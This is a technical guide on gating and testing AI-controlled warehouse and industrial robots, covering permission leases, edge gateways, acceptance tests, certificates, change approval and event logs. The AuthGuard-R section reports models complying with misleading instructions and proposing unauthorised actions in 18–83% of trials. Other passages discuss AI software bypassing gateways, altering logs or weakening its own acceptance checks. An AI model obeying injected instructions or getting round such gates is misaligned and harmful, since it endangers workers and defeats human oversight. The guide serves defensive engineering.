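| Withdrawn permission | The manager closes the aisle for a stock count | The robot follows an exit planned for this stage of the task |

An operator may withdraw permission while the robot is working properly and nobody is in danger. The robot then has time to lower a raised pallet or leave the aisle, but this exit is also a motion, so it needs approval in advance. A builder could generate the exits together with the main trajectory, check them all, and include their hashes in the same lease. The robot would then only have to select an exit, which would avoid most of the calculation that the excavator made after each closure.

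What the robot should do when it loses permission depends on why the permission ended. If the aisle is closed for a stock count, the robot should probably drive slowly to the nearest end. If the manager closed the aisle because of a chemical spill, the robot should stop where it is, because driving on could spread the chemical. The message that withdraws permission should therefore specify what the robot does next, and the robot needs a default for messages that don't.

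Many factories already have part of such a plan. Gill-Lakhowal mentions the positions that valves take when they lose power, and the operating states that PackML defines for packaging machines and ISA-88 defines for batch processes. He advises engineers to check whether these cover every stage at which permission could end, and to test this by withdrawing permission at random points. Engineers should also record who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuators.

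The safety controller must be able to interrupt an exit. If the manager closes an aisle to protect someone working on the floor there, permission software without a safety rating should not be the only thing that keeps the robot out. The site also needs a barrier, a safety-rated zone or another suitable safeguard.

Ordinary stop commands should never have to wait for permission. D'Agati and colleagues exempt them from every check that could delay or refuse them, and emergency stops bypass XAIR. They also found that a stop has to cancel earlier commands. Without this rule, 238 of 330 restart commands went out after the stop because they had still been waiting for their own check, compared with none when the rule was applied.

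### Checking permission on the robot

A remote server can issue permissions, but it is too slow and too easily cut off to enforce them during a motion. An edge controller on the robot should therefore verify and monitor them.

The computing load is modest. On one core of a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, XAIR validated 167 to 168 requests a second, with a median time of about 6 milliseconds per request. In separate tests of the whole system on such boards, about 4 milliseconds passed between the last check and the release of the command.

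Anyone who can check a MAC can also create one, because both steps use the same secret key. If a remote server issues the leases, each robot should have its own key, so that a thief who extracts one robot's key cannot forge leases for the others. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the server signs with a private key and the robot needs only the public key to check the signature. Either way, the AI software must not be able to read secret keys or replace public ones. A secure element, a chip designed to protect keys, can hold the robot's own keys and identity.

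If the robot's clock runs behind the server's, the robot will accept leases that have already expired. D'Agati and colleagues subtract the largest expected clock difference from the lease's permitted age. One of their computers was off by about 55 milliseconds, so a 2-second lease would be valid for only 1.945 seconds. The robot can avoid comparing clocks by starting its own timer when it requests a lease and treating the lease as expired 2 seconds later. Because the server issues the lease after the request, the timer always runs out before the lease does.

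**Lost connections.** A robot that has lost its connection cannot receive a withdrawal, so its permission has to run out by itself. For a long drive, the server can issue a short lease for each stretch of the route. Suppose each lease lasts 2 seconds and the manager closes the aisle just after the server has issued one. If the robot notices the closure only when the lease expires, it travels up to

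1.2 × 2 = 2.4 metres

before it starts to brake. A local check every 10 milliseconds reduces this to 12 millimetres. Braking at 1.6 metres per second squared adds 0.45 metres in both cases.

The 12 millimetres are measured from the moment the withdrawal reaches the robot. If the message takes 100 milliseconds to arrive, the robot travels another 12 centimetres. A builder should use both methods, because the frequent check responds quickly when the connection works, and the lease limits the distance travelled when it doesn't. The lease's 2 seconds must run from the moment it is issued. If they ran from the start of each stretch, a robot that already held the next lease could drive on for another 2.4 metres.

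Very short leases can stop the robot unnecessarily. If the wireless connection drops for a second whenever the robot moves between access points, a half-second lease will stop it every time. In the tests of XAIR, the software began to refuse valid commands when messages took longer to arrive than their permitted age. The builder should measure the delays and dropouts on site, then choose the shortest lease that won't expire during the usual ones.

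The gateway has to remember which leases the robot has used, even after a power failure. *AuthGuard-R* warns that restoring an old backup could make a used permission valid again, and suggests a counter that can only go up. Version numbers can also repeat. In one of the XAIR experiments, the test program restarted its number at zero and began to reuse values after about 327 seconds. This did not affect the short tests, but in a factory an old command could match a reused number.

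If the gateway crashes, the motion controller must reject new motions and start the exit for any motion under way. It must not fall back on taking commands directly from the AI model.

### ROS 2 security, AuthGuard-R and Wilder X

Many robots run on ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs exchange messages. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) presents security tools that let a builder give each program a cryptographic identity, encrypt the messages and restrict which programs may send motion commands. This helps enforce the no-bypass condition, because the motion controller can reject commands from any program except the gateway.

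Transport security of this kind verifies who sent a message, but not whether the operator approved its contents. If a planner with a valid identity requests a drive to the wrong bay, the message still arrives encrypted and intact. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) also notes that the tools work only with DDS, one family of communication software, and still need better monitoring.

*AuthGuard-R* describes a gateway that compares each proposed action with a mission signed by the operator. The mission names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects, areas and numerical limits. A separate gate checks physical safety. Each value also carries a label for its source. For example, the camera may report that a sign reads "station closed", but only a newly signed mission can change the destination.

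In 240 trials, two language models received misleading instructions and proposed 109 unauthorised actions. The gateway rejected all of them. One model complied in 18–20% of trials and the other in 60–83%. This difference is another reason not to rely on a model's own refusals. In a separate test, the system accepted all seven harmless actions.

No gateway can make up for a condition missing from the mission. In an early run, the mission allowed the robot to return to its base, but its author had forgotten to add "only if the battery is low", so the gateway accepted an untimely return. The tests used symbolic actions, such as "move to room 101", and have not yet included a simulator or a working ROS 2 robot.

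The table compares what the three designs would do on the warehouse robot, assuming that nothing bypasses them.

| Situation | ROS 2 transport security | *AuthGuard-R* | Leases as in the excavator study |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown computer sends a motion command | Rejects it | Rejects it without a valid signed mission | Rejects it without a valid lease |
| The robot's own planner requests the wrong bay | Delivers it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
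| A program substitutes another trajectory to the right bay | Delivers it if the program may send commands | May accept it if the action stays within the mission | Rejects it |
| The manager revokes permission during the drive | Has no effect | Rejects the next action | Stops the current motion |

The start-up Wilder X proposes to put a similar check next to the machine, according to Robotics 24/7's *Wilder X unveils a proposed machine-side governance boundary for physical AI* (2026). The company says that its design, called WCSA, would check who is asking, whether their authority is current, and whether the machine and its surroundings are ready. It would then give one of five answers:

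- Deny the request if required proof is missing.
- Narrow it if the evidence supports only a safer part.
- Hold it if information conflicts.
- Allow it while all the proof remains current.
- Restore operation after a fault or stop only on fresh evidence.

A "narrow" answer would be a useful addition to a plain yes or no because it could, for example, let the robot drive to bay 4 at half speed. But the design is still a plan, and the claims about it come from the company, Wilder X. It reports two provisional patent applications and detailed engineering documents, but says these do not prove a completed prototype or a validated safety function. Its first planned test would use a low-voltage robot arm behind a guard to find out whether a separate device can reliably withhold the motion-enabling signal when evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory. The company is still seeking partners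 and funding for that test, so a builder cannot yet rely on the design.

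## Testing the installed system and approving later changes

Wilder X's planned test would cover a single device on a bench. The builder of a working robot has to test the whole installation, using the actual floor, network, load and AI model. Changing any of these later can invalidate the results, so the builder also needs a rule for which tests to repeat.

### Six acceptance tests

The builder should write down each limit before testing, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever stopping distance the robot achieved.

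| Test | Measurement | Pass criterion | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes to the motors | Wheel movement while the gate refuses every command | No movement by any route | A wheel turns, or a drive accepts a new setting |
| Sensor faults | Time from the fault to the robot's response | The planned response, within the time the safety calculation allows | The robot keeps its speed |
| Communication faults | Distance from the last valid message to standstill | No more than the timeout and braking allow | An old command takes effect after reconnection |
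| Stopping under full computing load | Time and distance from detection to standstill | The longest of at least ten stops is within the calculated distance | Stops get longer as the load rises |
| Withdrawn permission | Time until the exit begins, and where the robot ends up | The exit planned for that stage, within approved space | The robot finishes the task or drops its load |
| Restart | Movement after each step of the restart | None until every required step is complete | The robot resumes its old trajectory |

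The tester looks for routes to the motors, first in the wiring and network diagrams and then on the machine, which may have a forgotten maintenance cable or a second wireless adapter. With the drive wheels off the floor, the tester sends a command to move slowly from the AI computer, the remote control, the maintenance port and the fleet software. The tester then uses the AI computer to try to reset a stop, restore motor power and shrink a protective zone. All of these attempts should fail.

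Unplugging a sensor is the easiest fault to inject, but faults that leave the signal looking normal reveal more. For example, a camera may repeat its last image, or a pallet may knock a scanner 2 degrees out of line, which shifts the measured position of an object 3 metres away by about 10 centimetres. To test a stop function with two channels, the tester disables one at a time. The remaining channel should still stop the robot, and the robot should not restart until someone repairs the fault.

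To test communication faults, the tester cuts the wireless link in the middle of a lease, then delays, repeats and reorders messages. With a 2-second lease, the warehouse robot should travel no more than 2.85 metres, including braking, after the server issues its last lease. The tester should also watch what happens on reconnection, when queued messages may all arrive at once.

The stopping test combines the worst conditions the robot will meet. The AI computer processes a crowded scene while it records data and updates its map, and the robot carries its heaviest load at top speed on the most slippery floor. An external instrument should measure the stop, because an overloaded computer may log events late. The time between the scanner's detection and the loss of motor torque should not depend on the AI software. If it grows with the computing load, the AI software and the safety system share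 a processor, memory or network that the builder thought was separate.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues withdrew permission at ten points, from 0.8 to 17.3 seconds after dispatch, covering every phase of the excavator's motion. A warehouse test should include withdrawals when the forks are under the pallet, when the pallet has just left the rack, and when the robot is already following an exit. Random timing alone can miss a short stage. If lifting the pallet clear takes half a second of a one-minute task, a random withdrawal has a 1 in 120 chance of landing in that stage, and the tester would need about 360 withdrawals for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

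After each kind of stop, the tester restores power, releases the emergency button, clears the zone and reconnects the network, one step at a time. The tester also places a box in the robot's old path during the stop to see whether the robot makes a new plan or finishes its old commands.

One measure that Or proposes for scoring the gate in such tests is the share of invalid proposals in which the gate intervenes. Another counts only interventions that come before the command takes effect. If the gate catches 196 of 200 invalid proposals but acts too late on ten of them, it scores 98% on the first measure and 93% on the second. The second figure matters for safety. The tester also has to count how many valid proposals the gate interrupts, because a gate that refuses everything scores 100% on both measures.

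### What test counts can show

If a robot fails with probability *p* in each independent scenario, the chance that it passes *n* scenarios in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure probability that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Zero failures in 10,000 scenarios therefore gives an upper bound of about 3 failures per 10,000 scenarios. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 per 10,000, and the tester would need to run nearly 16,000 scenarios in total, without another failure, to bring it back to 3 per 10,000.

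The bound holds only if the scenarios are independent and resemble the robot's real work. Ten thousand simulated runs in the same 50 scenes, with slightly different starting positions, contain much less information than runs in 10,000 different scenes. Even a valid bound is far weaker than a performance level requires. If the robot encounters people ten times an hour, a bound of 3 failures per 10,000 encounters is 3 × 10⁻³ failures per hour, which is 3,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

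Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour from operating experience alone takes about 3 million hours without a failure, as calculated earlier. This is 342 years for one robot running continuously, or five years for 100 robots that each work 6,000 hours a year. If a company replaces the model every month and the safety function depends on that model, the count of hours restarts each month. The same 100 robots log 50,000 hours in a month, which can support a rate of only 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

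The rest of the evidence must come from the architecture, component data and fault analysis, and the acceptance tests support it by causing faults on purpose. The scanner in the earlier calculation fails dangerously about once in 12.5 million hours, so a fleet of 100 robots might run for 20 years before one such failure, whereas a tester can inject ten such faults in an afternoon. But fault injection cannot reveal faults that nobody thought to list.

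### How to read a certificate

A certificate applies to a named version of a named product, assessed against specific requirements. Two announcements from February 2026 mention ISO 10218 and involve companies in the SGS testing group, but they cover very different things. One is Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026). The other, from SGS, concerns an arm from the Chinese manufacturer DOBOT.

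| | Mantis MR-1 | DOBOT CR 30H Series |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Safety certification | Verification of Conformity |
| Requirements | ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1 | Only the cybersecurity elements of ISO 10218-1 |
| Edition | Not stated | 2025 |
| Functions | 47 built-in safety functions, all PL d according to the company | Access control, secure communication, and protection of settings, ports and software updates |
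| Main question it leaves open | Whether the finished installation is safe | How reliably the robot stops |

The edition is not stated, which matters because the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 left many functional safety requirements implied. A buyer of the MR-1 should ask for the certificate and check which edition it cites.

The MR-1 arm can move at up to 10 metres per second, and Mantis Robotics advertises it for use without fences. A PL d rating does not establish that a particular workplace leaves enough room for the arm to stop, so the integrator still has to assess the gripper, the workpiece and the separation distance under ISO 10218-2, which the announcement does not mention. The company credits the arm's safety to "Physical AI" and to a system that detects nearby objects. A buyer should ask whether the certified detection function includes any learned component and, if so, how the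 assessors examined it.

DOBOT's announcement calls the document a "certification" in the headline but describes a verification in the text. It also lists ISO 13849 and ISO/TS 15066 certifications for the wider CR Series, with payloads of up to 16 kilograms. It doesn't make clear whether these certifications cover the CR 30H.

Neither document certifies every behaviour of an AI model that a customer adds later. The MR-1's safety functions may keep the arm from hitting a worker, but they don't check whether a new model picks up the right chemical. DOBOT's verification may make it harder for an intruder to change the settings, but an authorised model can still make a bad decision. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise distinguishes evidence about components from conformity with a standard, which assessors have to judge for the integrated system under its operating conditions.

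A certificate also describes the product only on the day it was assessed. *ARC* (2026) argues that this suits products that stay the same, but not robots that learn on site or receive remote updates, which may be substantially different 90 days later. The paper proposes an authorisation that lapses when current performance data no longer support it. Such data can reveal a gradual decline, but a rare dangerous fault may injure someone before it affects any average. The builder therefore still has to approve each change in advance.

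### Approving a change

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change, followed by targeted tests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation for major ones. For the warehouse robot, the analysis might lead to these rules:

| Change | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New AI model | Computing delays, monitor thresholds, the expected number of stops | Task tests, stopping under full load, monitor calibration |
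| New tool | The hazard analysis, the robot's reach, the planned exits | Risk assessment, separation distances, withdrawal tests |
| Heavier payload | Braking distance and stability | Stopping tests with the new load, size of the protective zones |
| New site | Assumptions about people, floor grip, lighting and wireless delays | Choice of standards, hazard analysis, all six acceptance tests |
| New safety setting | The safety function itself | Calculation and validation of that function, approval by an authorised person |

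Even a small change, such as a heavier payload, may require new tests. Suppose a heavier pallet increases the total mass of the robot and its load by half, but the brakes can apply only the same force. Deceleration falls from 1.6 to about 1.07 metres per second squared, so the braking distance at 1.2 metres per second grows from 0.45 to 0.68 metres. A protective zone with a 20-centimetre margin would be too short for this increase.

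A change can slow a robot's control system without affecting task performance. In a hypothetical example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), new camera firmware leaves a robot's success rate at 96% but raises its 99th-percentile control delay from 72 to 128 milliseconds, exceeding the 100-millisecond deadline. The operator should immediately restrict the robot's motion, halt the rollout and restore the last validated combination of firmware, model and calibration. Restoring only the model would not fix the delay, because the firmware caused it.

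Units can cause a similar problem. Many models output numbers on a normalised scale, which other software converts into physical speeds. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that an update to this scale can invalidate a limit written in the old units. If full scale rises from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second, for example, a normalised limit of 0.8 permits 1.2 metres per second instead of 0.8. Limits in metres per second, checked against measured speed, avoid this problem.

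The same paper discusses who may change the safety boundary. In one of its examples, a research system called ENPIRE, coding agents can use the safety and verification services but cannot modify them. In another, RegenHarness, the updater may not weaken its own acceptance rule. A company likewise needs to separate the people or programs that improve the model from those that approve it.

After the impact analysis, the new model can take over in stages. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) first check that the new version fits the robot's interfaces, permissions, expected behaviour and recovery plans. They then run it in an isolated test environment and afterwards in "shadow" mode, where it receives live inputs but controls nothing. If it passes, it goes into service under monitoring, and the old version is kept ready in case it needs to be restored.

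They compared this procedure with immediate replacement in a simulated manipulation task, over six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. Immediate replacement reached 72.9% task success, but its rate of unsafe activations rose to 60% by the last round. The staged procedure reached 67.4% with no unsafe activations. Shadow mode also exposed regressions that the isolated tests had missed, which the researchers reported as 40% of all regressions.

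Rolling back to the old version worked in only 79.8% of the cases in which the new one drifted after activation. A robot therefore needs a fallback that works even if the rollback fails. Shadow mode can't show whether the new model can recover from its own mistakes, because the old model still controls the robot. A trial on a few robots in a restricted area can test this before the whole fleet receives the update.

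Some developers also want to automate approval. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), there is still little direct evidence for automatic recertification of continuously updated systems, so a person should make the final decision.

### When an unchanged gate is enough

Repeating the full safety case for every model update would be slow, and a sound architecture can make it unnecessary. Nesti and colleagues note that engineers proposed Simplex partly so that they could update controllers on running systems. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a form in which the monitor and the fallback are certified in advance, so the machine stays under control even if an update introduces bugs.

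A builder can keep the existing safety case if all these conditions hold:

- The gate, the fallback, the rated sensors and the safety settings are identical to the tested versions, and the model still has no other route to the motors.
- The safety case assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, such as a top speed that only the model enforces.
- The new model uses the same units and interfaces, and the safety checks still meet their deadlines while it runs.
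- The robot's tools, payloads, tasks and site stay the same.
- The robot does not need its safety functions more often than the designers assumed.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a Category 2 stop function tests itself every 3.6 seconds, often enough for ten triggers an hour. If a new model drives closer to people and causes 50 triggers an hour, the tests must run every 0.72 seconds, even though the safety controller hasn't changed.

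The safety argument also depends on timing. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that Simplex protects the machine only if the safety controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle. A fault in an operating system they share with the AI model could crash both the controller and the module.

Even when every condition holds, the builder has to test whether the new model performs its task and recalibrate any monitor that learned from the old one. A gate that certifies a whole set of actions, as Wan's team proposed, suits frequent updates because the set does not depend on which model proposes the actions.

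*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) sets a stricter criterion. It requires that learning cannot bypass the safety logic and that the system's safety is verified after any retraining. A builder can meet this criterion by checking and recording the five conditions for each update. The builder then mainly has to prove that the gate and the fallback work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as one school of thought. In another, designers make no assumptions about the backup controller. Instead, the system calculates the backup controller's path during operation, so that the machine can always return to the latest safe trajectory. The software that calculates this path then needs the same scrutiny.

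### The event record

After an accident, investigators need to know what the robot measured, what action the model proposed and why the gate allowed it. For each decision, Or suggests recording nine fields. The examples show what these fields might contain when the warehouse robot meets a partly blocked aisle.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Observations | Camera images and scanner readings, with their times |
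| Proposed action | Drive down aisle 7 at 1.2 metres per second |
| Estimated state | Robot's position, map version, clear floor of 0.9 metres |
| Reliability of the state | Possible error of 0.1 metres, no sensor warnings |
| Active limits | 0.95 metres needed to stop, aisle 7 open |
| Decision | Modify |
| Replacement or fallback | Drive at 1.0 metre per second |
| Timing | Times of the proposal and decision, and the latest time to intervene |
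| Audit trail | Versions of the model and gate, identifiers of the limits, reason for the decision |

A builder should also log the lease number, a checksum of the safety settings, the safety controller's signals and the measured motion. Without the signals and motion data, investigators could determine the gate's output but not whether the robot's motion matched it. The clocks must agree closely enough to show whether the manager closed the aisle before or after the robot set off.

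The robot should record approvals as well as refusals, because a silent failure appears in the log as an approval. The log is small enough to keep if images are stored separately. Ten decisions a second at 2 kilobytes each take up 72 megabytes an hour, or about 430 gigabytes over a year of 6,000 working hours. The robot can keep images from the seconds around each intervention or collision, plus a random sample from normal operation. The AI software may add entries but must not be able to change or delete them.

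### Injuries, findings and allegations

Public accounts of dangerous robots often mix allegations with findings. In one widely reported case, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

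Thubron reports further allegations in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls*. Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots could fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also says the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to investors. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. Gizmodo quotes his claim that in his first week he found "no formal safety procedures" and no system for reporting incidents.

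None of these statements is a finding by a court or a safety regulator. If the gash happened as described, it would show that the robot could exert dangerous force, but not how often it malfunctioned or whether a learned model caused the movement. The suit is about Gruendel's dismissal, so a court could decide why Figure dismissed him without deciding how dangerous its robots were.

Investigators and regulators have reached firmer conclusions about self-driving cars. Or cites three cases:

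- After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, US investigators named Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.
- In 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits because its cars posed an unreasonable risk and the company had misrepresented safety information.
- A recall in the same year covered 2,031,220 Teslas because the controls on their Autopilot system did not do enough to prevent misuse.

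Or offers these cases only as analogies, since none of the cars ran on a vision-language-action model. The cases still show that regulators examine a company's oversight and honesty as well as its software, which is another reason to keep records that the company cannot secretly alter.

The public record on robots is too sparse to provide an injury rate. Calculating one would require the number of hours robots worked near people, consistent reporting of injuries and near misses, and evidence of whether a learned model chose the motion. A company without an incident-reporting system, as Gruendel alleges of Figure, would add nothing to that record however many incidents it had. Even a reliable report of no injuries can be weak evidence of safety. Zero injuries in 100,000 robot-hours is compatible with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 180 injuries a year in a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work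 6,000 hours.
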